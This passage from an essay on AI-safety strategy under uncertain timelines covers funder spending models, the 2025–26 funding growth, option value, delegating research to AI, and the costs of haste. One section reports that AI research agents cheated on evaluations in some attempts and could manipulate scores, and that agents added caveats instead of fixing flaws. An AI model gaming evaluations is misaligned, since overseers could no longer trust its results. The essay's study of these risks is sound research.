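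These rates also assume that the funder knows how hard the problem is. In a later addition, Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for a plan that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with a single rate change was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He warns that these results come from few samples. For a funder who doesn't know how hard the problem is, they are still a better guide than the 35% rate.

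Anyone using the table today should compare timelines by years remaining, not by date, because the 2030 median was about eight years away in 2022. Ord's median of 2038 is now about twelve years away, so it falls between the first two columns. Kokotajlo's early-2026 median was about four years away, which is shorter than any in the table.

### What FTX did to the inputs

In 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of the money meant for AI risk each year. They recommended spending at least 5%.

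Their $32.3 billion estimate of the effective altruism community's wealth included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of their post. They based their 20% growth rate on the community's growth from $10 billion in 2015, which would have been about 6% a year without his fortune. They had tested growth rates as low as 5%, which lowered the best spending rate but left it above what funders were spending. The model's main version also leaves out the risk that a fortune being saved for later will disappear, as Bankman-Fried's did.

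### Money kept for a late warning

One reason to hold money back is that the last months before AGI might be recognisable. Cook and Corlouer call this a *fire alarm*. In their model, the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of her remaining money. Compared with no warning, the model's measure of success is 36% higher if she can spend 10% of her money over six months, and 56% higher if she can spend 20% over a year.

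In the model, a warning increases spending before the alarm, though it might be expected to favour saving. Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should learn to recognise the alarm and have a plan ready for it. Panic, secrecy and slow transactions could all prevent funders from using their money well at that point.

However, the 36% and 56% aren't reliable because, as Trammell noticed, the value of late spending depends on whether the funder counts her money in millions or billions. The model represents worse returns after the alarm with a smaller exponent, 0.05 for research instead of 0.3. Suppose the funder spends $800 million a year. In millions, 800^0.3 is 7.4 and 800^0.05 is 1.4, so returns fall as intended. In billions, 0.8^0.3 is 0.94 and 0.8^0.05 is 0.99, so returns rise slightly.

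Cook has since called this part of the model "subtly problematic" and said he hasn't recalculated the results. He used millions, so the error probably didn't reverse the effect he intended. The error doesn't affect the table of spending rates, which assumes no warning.

### When saving for late AI wins

Someone who expects AGI soon might still save for the possibility that it comes late. Cook and Corlouer found that this is only occasionally the best plan. It is best only if the chance of success is low now, a level of preparedness that the funder can reach within a few decades would bring a large gain, and the risk of other catastrophes in the meantime is small. Influence must also either stay fairly cheap or not matter much.

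Suppose a funder could spend everything now and raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, or invest for twenty years and then raise it to 40%. Even if there is only a 15% chance that AGI takes that long, saving adds about 6 percentage points to the chance of success, while spending now adds at most 0.4. In Cook and Corlouer's own example, the median date for AGI is 2030 and the chance of success is 0.1% if AGI arrives immediately.

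Even with a median timeline of 2050, heavy spending now is sometimes the better choice in the model. This happens when influence is necessary, research can't replace it, and it will soon be too expensive. A funder who saves until 2040 may then no longer be able to buy the influence she needs.

### Why the models disagree

If the median AGI timeline is eight to ten years, one model recommends that funders spend 5% of their money a year, and Cook and Corlouer's recommends 25–35%. The biggest difference between the models is probably that donors in the first want to have money left after AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer's funder gets no value from leftover money. An early draft of the first model also gave such money no value, and its donors spent much more each decade, sometimes everything they had.

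The models also differ in how they handle large budgets. In the model with slower spending, donors can turn any amount of money into research immediately, so they lose nothing by spending it all at once. In Cook and Corlouer's model, $1 billion produces about five times as much research when spent over ten years as when spent in one, before accounting for research going out of date. Donors in that model therefore have to start early.

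The percentages aren't fully comparable either. If capital grows by 20% a year because new donors keep joining, a funder can spend 15% and still have more money the next year.

The best spending rate depends heavily on what the funder is spending, as Cook and Corlouer's second model shows. In that model, a community builds up skills, people and trust, then uses them for work that quickly goes out of date. The model's best rate is 5–10% of this capacity a year if the median AI timeline is 2030, and no more than about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050.

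Trammell thought the overall approach was reasonable for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but that its errors made the numbers unreliable. The best plan for a donor who controls only part of the budget also depends on what other donors plan to do and how they will respond. Cook replied that AI safety funders have similar enough goals for the model to treat them as one funder. That assumption was easier to defend in 2022, when a few funders dominated the field, than it will be if thousands of AI company employees start giving.

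Another commenter suspected that much faster spending would do harm, for example by giving the community a reputation for wasting money. Such harm can't occur in the model, where extra spending always helps at least a little.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Funders now spend far more than they did in 2022. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation reports its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding:

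| Year | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in AI funding in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. This growth was faster than its leaders had expected. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might focus on creating organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028.

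Shorter timelines are only part of why Coefficient Giving thinks money that organisations receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. It also expects a lot of new money to reach the field and wants organisations to be ready for it, and they need time to hire and plan. It adds that most of its work is worth doing even if AI comes late.

It is hard to say what share of the available capital this represents. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. An article that Good Ventures quotes on its website puts his fortune at around $15 billion. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from other donors, so the couple probably gave about 5% of their wealth across all causes.

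The spending rate for AI alone depends on how much of the fortune is meant for AI. If it is one-sixth, the fraction Cook and Corlouer used for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), $1 billion is 40% of that share. If it is one-half, in line with AI's share of this year's grants, the rate is about 13%. Both estimates are probably too high, because some of the $1 billion comes from other donors and some grants last several years. Even so, the rate has risen well above the 3% of 2022.

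The increase partly follows an old plan. In Open Philanthropy's early years, GiveWell, the charity evaluator it grew out of, described a budget of 5% a year, followed by "peak giving" once the staff could evaluate enough grants. Tuna says in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", which would eventually use up their money. They might therefore have increased their giving around now even without shorter timelines, though probably not their AI giving by this much.

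### Donors whose wealth comes from AI

*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) projects that donors with OpenAI and Anthropic wealth will give $37 billion a year if they spend 10% of it annually. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, the figure would be around $100 billion. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that giving at the lower level would equal four or five Gates Foundations. Only part of the money would go to AI safety.

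New funding may arrive late. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), by someone who works in AI safety communications and fieldbuilding, points out that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion but hasn't said when it will spend the money. Anthropic's employees may have to wait months after the company goes public before they can sell their shares. The post urges existing donors to give now, because nobody else can pay for work that must happen before the new money arrives.

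Some recipients also can't accept the new money. METR, for instance, could not take funds from the OpenAI Foundation and remain a credible independent evaluator of OpenAI. Existing donors with no stake in an AI company will still be useful to such groups after the new donors arrive.

Will MacAskill draws the opposite conclusion in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, suggesting that large donors invest now and do most of their giving once AI is rapidly improving itself. They could then pay for AI to research problems such as biodefence and interpretability (how AI systems work internally). His proposal goes further than Forethought's earlier advice that funders concentrate on timelines near 2035. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and worries that it could fail for large ones if learning to give well takes years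 of experience that AI can't shorten.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, an August 2026 reply from the funding platform Manifund, cites MacAskill's estimate that a large donor might give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund suggests 30–50%. Ignoring investment growth, MacAskill's figure works out to about 1.5% of the remaining budget a year, and Manifund's to 10–18%.

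Manifund's best argument for spending now is that other donors will give far more later. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, which is half of this year's philanthropic funding. If she waits and her investments grow tenfold, she has $10 billion. But the people who will give later already own AI shares, so their wealth grows tenfold too. If they would have given $100 billion a year, they will give $1 trillion instead, and her share falls from 50% to 1%. With logarithmic returns, her $10 billion then does about one-fiftieth as much good as her $1 billion would do now. The example exaggerates the effect for AI safety, because many of the new donors will support other causes.

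Manifund also argues that by the time AI can run a foundation, people may already have lost control. The disagreement is partly about aims. As one commenter notes, MacAskill puts more weight on improving the future if humanity survives than on preventing extinction, and a donor with that aim has more reason to wait.

Both sides support making grants now that help donors give more effectively later. MacAskill thinks these will often be the best current use of money. Manifund believes these include much of what donors would fund anyway, since ordinary grants also start organisations and show funders what works.

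### Can the field absorb more money?

Spending faster helps only if somebody can use the money. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 are about $900,000 for each of the 1,100 or so people who worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025. That overstates what each person receives, because many grants last several years, go to universities or pay for computing power. Some are also very large, such as the $160 million approved for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and the more than $70 million over two years approved for Redwood Research, an established safety laboratory.

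Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth. It has shortened its investigations, and most grants now need the approval of only one person besides the lead investigator. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute twelve days after the first conversation. *We need unhobbled donors* says good projects elsewhere often wait three to six months for a decision.

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it competes for staff with AI companies that pay safety researchers millions of dollars a year. Higher salaries can attract some of these researchers to nonprofits but don't increase the total number of experienced researchers in the short run.

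These limits are a reason to spend some money on helping the field absorb more. Coefficient Giving finds that helping to start an organisation takes far more work per dollar at first than supporting an existing one, but can produce better results later. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows and was run without permanent full-time staff. A funder who expects to have only a year or two would do better to give existing teams more computing power and staff. One who expects to have five years can also pay for new founders and grantmakers, who will give later donors more to fund.

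## Reasons to wait and keep options open

A funder who trains grantmakers in 2026 can leave the choice of 2029 projects to them, and they will know more by then. Economists call the expected gain from keeping a choice open until people know more *option value*. Unspent money also has option value. Option value is a reason to delay even a good plan, but a longer delay raises the chance that advanced AI arrives before the plan is carried out.

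### The value of learning and the cost of delay

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, pointed out a flaw in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a government can develop a valley or preserve it, and development looks slightly better on average. Under the ordinary test, the government should develop it. But development can't be undone, whereas a government that preserves the valley this year can still develop it next year, when it knows more about the valley's value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought a similar idea to a wide audience in 1994 with their work on irreversible business investments.

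Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, uses a two-period model to compare two measures of the value of waiting. The *quasi-option value* of Arrow, Fisher and Henry is how much more waiting is worth when you expect to learn something than when you don't. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much better off you are if you can wait and learn than if you have to decide now or never. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, split the second measure into the value of new information and the value of postponement alone. The value of postponement alone can be negative, and usually is for someone who might run out of time.

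Suppose a policy researcher could draft either a national law or an international treaty. She thinks there is a 50% chance that only the law would work and a 50% chance that only the treaty would. The right draft is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, so if she commits now, her work has an expected value of 5. If she waits a year, there is a chance i that she learns which draft is right. There is also a chance h that transformative AI arrives first and makes both worthless. If she learns the answer, she gets 10, and if she doesn't, she still has to guess. Waiting is therefore worth:

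[10i + 5(1 − i)] × (1 − h) = 5(1 + i)(1 − h)

This is more than 5 when:

h < i / (1 + i)

If she has a 20% chance of learning the answer, she should wait if the hazard is below about 17%. At a hazard of 10%, delay alone would cut the value of her work from 5 to 4.5. The chance of learning adds 0.9, the quasi-option value, so waiting is worth 5.4. Her net gain of 0.4 from waiting is Dixit and Pindyck's option value. At a hazard of 30%, waiting is worth only 4.2, and she should choose a draft now.

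| Forecast | Chance that AI arrives within the year | Chance of an answer needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, average over five years | 4.4% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo (early 2026), first presidential term | 10% | 11% |
| Kokotajlo (early 2026), second term | 15% | 18% |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026), middle of its range for 2027 | 50% | 100% |

On the last forecast, even a guaranteed answer would only make waiting break even.

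The information doesn't have to be conclusive. A 20% chance of a definite answer is worth as much to her as a hint that is right 60% of the time. She could also wait longer than a year. If every year brings a 20% chance of an answer and a 10% hazard, waiting until she gets an answer is worth 6.4. Waiting is still worthwhile only if the hazard is below 17%, because each extra year is the same gamble.

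### Will the answer arrive in time?

A planner who waits to learn when AI will arrive may not find out in time to prepare. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says uncertainty about the timing is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us, when it will be too late for anything except knee-jerk responses. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar point about an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI makes research and technology advance much faster. They compare waiting for certainty to trying to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door.

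Forecasts have changed a lot from year to year. According to a graph in Ord's essay, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. In Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers, expected timelines were about 30% shorter in 2023 than in 2022. Ord notes that Kokotajlo's timeline had lengthened since 2023 while Erdil's had shortened, which is what we would expect if both were learning from the same evidence.

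These changes moved the middle of the forecasts but didn't narrow them much. The combined forecasts in both surveys still had 80% intervals running from years to centuries. So Ord is probably right that nobody will know the date in advance, but a planner only needs enough evidence to change her choice.

Suppose a five-year project is worth 1.6 times as much as one that pays off immediately. That is enough to justify choosing it on Ord's timeline but not on Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, so news that moved a planner from one timeline to the other would be valuable because it would change her choice. If the five-year project were worth four times as much, she would choose it on either timeline and have no reason to wait for the news.

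Evidence that AI will come soon may also arrive too late to use. If the forecasts based on METR's study of Anthropic are right, someone who waited for that study before deciding might have only a few months left to act. Evidence that AI will come late leaves more time, but it accumulates slowly because a single uneventful year rules out very little.

Even on very short timelines, a short wait can make sense when specific information is due on a known date. For example, a policy researcher deciding which party's officials to work with can wait for an election result. At a hazard of 50% a year, a two-month wait carries a risk of about 11%, so a 12% chance of a useful answer is enough to justify it.

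### When better tools are coming

As with engineering-heavy safety research, planners can also gain by waiting for better tools. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out how long to wait in 1999. Their short, half-joking paper from an Arizona observatory assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on today's machine, and a researcher waits s months before buying a new one, she finishes after:

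s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

Waiting makes a calculation finish sooner only if it would take more than 18/ln 2, or about 26, months if started now. For a longer calculation that would take N months, the best delay is 26 × ln(N/26) months. For a 41-month calculation, the best delay is about a year. The calculation then takes 26 months and finishes about three months earlier than if it had started immediately, and the researcher has the first year free.

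Adding a hazard rate for AI's arrival doesn't change this answer, because the start date that gives the earliest finish also gives the best chance of finishing in time. The hazard rate matters when someone waits past that date to save effort, because finishing later raises the chance that AI arrives first.

The threshold for waiting falls as progress speeds up. If coding time halves every year, the threshold is about 17 months for a project that is all coding. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the effective cognitive labour of AI models was growing more than twentyfold a year. At that rate, a job that AI could do alone should wait if it would take today's AI more than four months. Few projects are like this, since many have steps that must happen in order, or depend on experiments and people that a larger AI workforce can't speed up as much.

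The case for waiting also depends on the trend continuing. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the argument about delaying calculations, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If computers stopped improving as soon as the researcher with the 41-month calculation decided to wait, she would finish a year later than if she had started immediately. Since she could gain three months or lose twelve, she should wait only if she is about 80% sure that progress will continue.

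Work can be worth doing even with tools that will soon be outdated. *Computational Asteroseismology*, an astronomy thesis that cites Gottbrath and colleagues, reports that processor speeds quadrupled soon after its author's team built a specialised parallel computer. By then, a cheaper machine with 16 processors could have matched it, but the older computer had already made a new method of analysis feasible.

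### What people can leave to later AI

Some people would work on alignment and leave almost every other problem to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so other problems won't matter, while an aligned one can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some kinds of work. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for drugs by hand helps only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably come late, but they still want a few people to develop expertise in these areas.

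MacAskill and Moorhouse think the argument for leaving problems to later AI fails when a problem comes before the AI that could solve it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. Superintelligence couldn't then restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI can more easily take power for people who already have some than for itself.

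Some opportunities also close early. The United States and China could agree now that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. In principle, each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to make the deal. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The previous significant space agreement has lasted almost 60 years.

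Other work, such as negotiating treaties or training people who will still be making decisions, is slow however much AI is available. The officials and company leaders in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken their posts years earlier. But work that can't wait may still be a poor choice. At a hazard of 30% a year, a treaty that takes five years would have to be about six times as valuable as something that could take effect today to be equally worth pursuing.

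People can also make later AI more useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting data on important problems, writing well-defined questions for AI to work on, and changing the rules that stop officials from using the best models. They also want countries to agree not to send missions beyond the Solar System without broad approval. That agreement is valuable mainly because it keeps options open, so that society can use superintelligence to decide how to govern space settlement before it starts.

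### Could AI do the alignment research?

If AI can also do alignment research, people can leave even more to it. Two studies from 2026 tested AI agents on safety and machine-learning research and reached very different results, though both mainly used Claude Opus 4.8.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each one by training a small model for about 30 minutes, and tried to improve the model's score on several safety benchmarks. Methods were rejected if they clearly damaged the model's general abilities or copied a stronger model's answers.

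On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

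Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. But five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 before counting the computing power for training, not much less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

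In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing power. The researchers who had written those papers graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven experts whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the agents were poor at deciding what to do next. One planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When their own AI reviewers found fundamental flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. They also left more than half of their model credits unspent.

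Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions their own way. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result wasn't specific to one model. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test them.

Since both studies relied mainly on the same model, the difference probably comes from the tasks. Chen's agents had a score to improve, while Kirgis's had to decide what would count as an answer. This suggests that a safety researcher in 2026 has a better case for working on failures that nobody can measure yet than for spending two years searching for training methods that improve an existing benchmark. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people refine those methods. They add that some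 dangerous failures may appear only over days of work, which would make each test slow even for AI.

There must also be enough time to use the automated researchers. An AI that works ten times as fast as people would still need about five months to finish a research programme that would take people four years. People can safely leave the programme to AI only if they expect at least that long between the arrival of capable AI researchers and the point of no return. They also have to be able to trust the results. Chen's agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that an AI that optimised harder for a high score could manipulate the evaluation.

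### Working without closing off choices

Most people can keep their options open without spending a year doing nothing. The policy researcher could learn skills useful for both laws and treaties, such as negotiation or drafting. With a 20% chance of an answer and a 10% hazard, waiting is worth 5.4. A general skill worth more than 5.4 in either case is therefore better than waiting, even if it is only a little over half as valuable as the right specialised plan. The judgement that Kirgis's agents lacked, such as knowing when evidence is too weak to settle a question, is useful in many kinds of research, but nobody knows how long AI will remain bad at it.

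Dividing a long project into stages also creates an option to change course. Suppose a three-year project is worth 15 if its approach is right and nothing if it is wrong, and both are equally likely. The alternative is a series of one-year projects worth 3 each. A review after the first year would show whether the approach is right, so the researcher could switch to the short projects if it isn't.

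| Chance that AI arrives each year | Three short projects | Long project, no review | Long project, review after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 30% | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

In this example, the long project is the best choice only if it includes a review, and then only at a hazard of 10%, not 30%. At 30%, AI will probably arrive before the project pays off, even if the approach is right. The example assumes that a year is long enough to tell whether the approach is right. Researchers should therefore do the riskiest part of a project first, to find out early whether it will fail.

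A leave of absence can also keep a student's options open. Suppose a doctoral student is deciding between her degree and a policy job, with the same payoffs and probabilities as in the example of the law and the treaty. If she takes the job and learns that the degree was the right choice, she can go back, but she recovers only a fraction r of its value. Taking the job is then worth 5 + 5i(1 − h)r. With i at 20% and h at 10%, this beats waiting if r is more than about 44%. If she takes leave and can recover 70% of the degree's value, the job is worth 5.6. If she withdraws and can recover only 20%, it is worth 5.2, and she would do better to wait before choosing. Anyone thinking of resigning a place therefore has reason to ask first how long it will stay open and what funding would remain.

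Agreeing in advance on when to reconsider a plan also helps. When change is gradual, no single piece of news may seem important enough to prompt a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that society agree on a trigger for recognising an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half of the work of machine-learning researchers. They also recommend "if-then" commitments, in which a company or government promises to put certain safeguards in place if tests reveal a dangerous ability. Unless tests reveal one, such promises require little beyond the testing itself.

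An individual or a team can do something similar by writing down what evidence would make them change plans and what they would do instead. That evidence has to appear early enough for them to carry out the new plan. Someone who needs three months to change jobs and six more to produce anything useful needs a sign that is likely to appear at least nine months before her influence ends. For a researcher outside the AI companies, waiting until half of research is automated may be too late. She could choose an earlier sign, such as agents passing the kind of test that Kirgis and colleagues ran, and check for it every few months.

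## The costs of hurrying

A researcher who has seen her early sign will want to move fast, which she can do through speed or haste. *Speed* means less delay for the same work. *Haste* means less thought, less checking or less consent from the people affected. Suppose a policy team has six months to write a report. It could save six weeks through speed, by sending the draft to all its reviewers at once instead of one after another, or through haste, by skipping review.

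The break-even quality loss is the largest loss of quality that a given saving of time can justify. Using it requires an honest estimate of how much quality hurrying will sacrifice, but people in a hurry tend to skip the checks that would reveal this.

### Lower quality

Working quickly and feeling rushed can have different effects. In 2016, Dalal ALQahtani and colleagues asked 42 senior medical residents to diagnose eight written cases. Throughout the test, 23 of them received messages that they were behind schedule. They spent 96 seconds on each case, compared with 152 for the others, and made 37% more errors. In 2014, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues had asked one group of residents to be quick and another to be careful. The careful group took longer, but both groups got about 45% of their diagnoses right. The two studies used different cases and different doctors, so they only suggest that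 pressure, rather than speed, caused the extra errors.

These tasks took a minute or two each, while a funder or a researcher usually has weeks. Drug trials during the COVID-19 pandemic are a closer comparison. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed them in 2021 and found that only about 5% of trial arms were both randomised and large enough to give a usable answer.

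The RECOVERY trial in Britain was one of the exceptions. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after its organisers drafted the protocol, and announced in June that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives. Of the 2,104 patients assigned to the drug, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received usual care. The difference was much larger among patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% with usual care. Patients who needed no oxygen showed no benefit, so doctors also learned when not to use the drug.

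A trial with 100 patients in each group would have had about a 7% chance of detecting the overall benefit. It would have needed about 3,700 in each group for an 80% chance. RECOVERY's organisers saved time by using short forms, existing health records and drugs that hospitals already had. They still randomised patients and asked them or their representatives for consent.

RECOVERY is only a partial guide for AI safety work, because it had an outcome that nobody could dispute and a national health service to supply patients. Many AI safety projects have no agreed measure of success, and researchers cannot randomise governments. But ten small teams rushing to answer the same question may get a useful answer sooner by running one large study together.

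A rough answer can still be better than a good one that comes too late. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast in a hurry and asked readers to correct any mistakes. That was reasonable because they could fix a blog post the next day, whereas a legislature that passes a badly drafted law may need years to amend it.

### Speeding up the wrong project

Finishing sooner adds nothing if the plan is mistaken. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, makes this point in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows what would help, so it may make sense for her to work very long hours at a mind-numbing job. But someone who doesn't know how to solve her problem should usually protect her general abilities, because they are more likely to be useful than whatever she would trade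 them for.

Salamon thought AI risk was the second kind of emergency. Her advice rested more on this than on her AI timeline, which was so wide that neither two years nor thirty would have surprised her. People now understand some safety problems better than they did in 2022, as the benchmarks used by Chen and colleagues show. But Mowshowitz says he still hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

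At a hazard of 30% a year, a month's delay reduces a project's expected value by about 3%. A month spent checking the plan is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of choosing the right project from 50% to 52%.

People can also hurry by abandoning a good project. Elmore has seen people drop projects that might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse. She gives the example of PauseAI, where some people thought protests and local organising would take too long and wanted to concentrate on going viral. She thinks the protests have an effect all along, partly because they attract attention on social media.

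This mistake is more tempting when forecasts change often. In January 2026, the press reported that Kokotajlo had moved his dates later, and his updates in April and November moved them earlier. Anyone who changed projects after each announcement and took two months each time to find a new one would have lost half the year.

Benjamin Todd agreed with Elmore that people shouldn't adjust their plans from month to month, but he thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider them. Another commenter listed decisions that better forecasts would improve, including which administration to try to influence, whether to go to graduate school and when donors should spend. Elmore accepted that timelines matter for individual careers. She objected mainly to using them to choose policies, and one supporter argued that governments would need the same policies whether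 mass unemployment was five years away or seven.

### Exhaustion

Salamon calls skipping sleep, exercise and time with friends "borrowing from the future". Staying up may make sense if the emergency will be over in five hours, but if it will last a year, she expects a person to get more done by sleeping normally tonight.

Suppose someone produces 30% more this year by overworking, but then produces 30% less for two years. At a hazard of 30% a year, she has a 70% chance of reaching the second year and a 49% chance of reaching the third, so she should expect to lose 36% of a year's work to gain 30%. At 50% a year, she should expect to lose only about 23%, so overworking is worthwhile. Overworking therefore makes sense only if the hazard is much higher than most forecasts imply, or if recovery is quick.

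Salamon saw more burnout in AI safety than she thought useful. Some people were exhausting themselves in machine-learning internships that she doubted would help, and several told her they had lost the ability to have serious hobbies. She was describing her own circle, so her account doesn't establish how common the problem is.

Salamon also described how hurrying had harmed her. In about 2016 she wanted to try for a child, but decided that short timelines and her own ability to contribute meant she probably shouldn't. She had thought hard about this, and most of the people she consulted found the decision sound, even a few years later. In the discussion of her essay, she says she nevertheless fell into a kind of depression that was hard for her to notice, and in which she found it hard to care about anything.

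Rob Bensinger replied that many people need something closer to the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do much harder work without falling apart or giving up a full life. Salamon's essay allows for this, since an emergency can also wake people up and give them the courage to try something new. To tell whether an emergency is helping or harming people, she would look at whether they still exercise, keep a decent home and take an interest in new things. Ord says we are in a race without knowing whether it is a sprint or a marathon, but he doesn't think this uncertainty is an excuse to slack off either.

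### Slow research that nobody else will do

If everyone hurries, slow projects may get no support. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that this can happen even when the forecast they share is correct. If funders all rank projects the same way and each supports only the top few, the rest get nothing. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders conclude there are no good ones.

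Suppose AI has a 70% chance of arriving early, and the best overall division would give 30% of the money to the late scenario. If a hundred funders each back the more likely scenario, the late one will get nothing. A funder can avoid this mistake by asking what the others already support.

Benson-Tilsen's own median forecast was around 2075. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he debates Abram Demski, who gave about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029. Benson-Tilsen objects that confident forecasters see AI succeed at more and more tasks, then assume that current research will soon produce systems capable of truly original thought. He thinks this would take many new ideas about how intelligence works, and he sees no reason to expect them that soon.

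Demski replied that AI companies had already changed their methods twice when simple scaling fell short, first with chat training and then with reasoning models. They can also keep trying after each failure, and AI may not need every human ability before it can speed up its own development. The examples of AI's weaknesses in this exchange are now out of date, and METR's findings on faster AI research support Demski's view. But he admitted that his median had moved between decades and single-digit years depending on whom he had talked to recently. If many people form their timelines this way, their agreement is weak evidence.

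The best reason to neglect slow research is that it won't matter if a catastrophe happens first. This reason is weaker for people who can't do much about an early catastrophe. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI within five years would kill everyone, and suggests that people who can't help in that scenario stop worrying about it and work on something that would help in twenty or fifty years, such as ways to enhance human intelligence.

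### Compromises with today's leaders

Short timelines make the people now in power seem like the only ones who matter. In his Forethought essay, Ord advises anyone who takes long timelines seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please those people.

Suppose a policy researcher could double her influence until January 2029 by publicly defending the current US administration, but would have half her current influence afterwards. The deal is worthwhile only if at least a third of the decisions that matter to her will come before that date. In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance of transformative AI by then, which is slightly too low to justify the deal, but the November forecasts would justify it. This calculation counts only her influence, and some compromises are wrong even if they increase it.

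METR made a different kind of compromise when it let Anthropic redact its study of the company. Mother Jones reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic said the redacted evidence could have helped competitors speed up their own research. METR could have held out for better terms, but no law entitled it to access, and the public would probably have learned much less in 2026 if it had. METR limited the damage by disclosing how much Anthropic had removed.

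### Acting alone

An emergency can also seem to excuse acts that people would normally rule out, such as breaking a promise or going ahead before colleagues agree. In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described one danger, which they called the *unilateralist's curse*. If several people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. For example, if ten people independently consider a harmful plan, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead.

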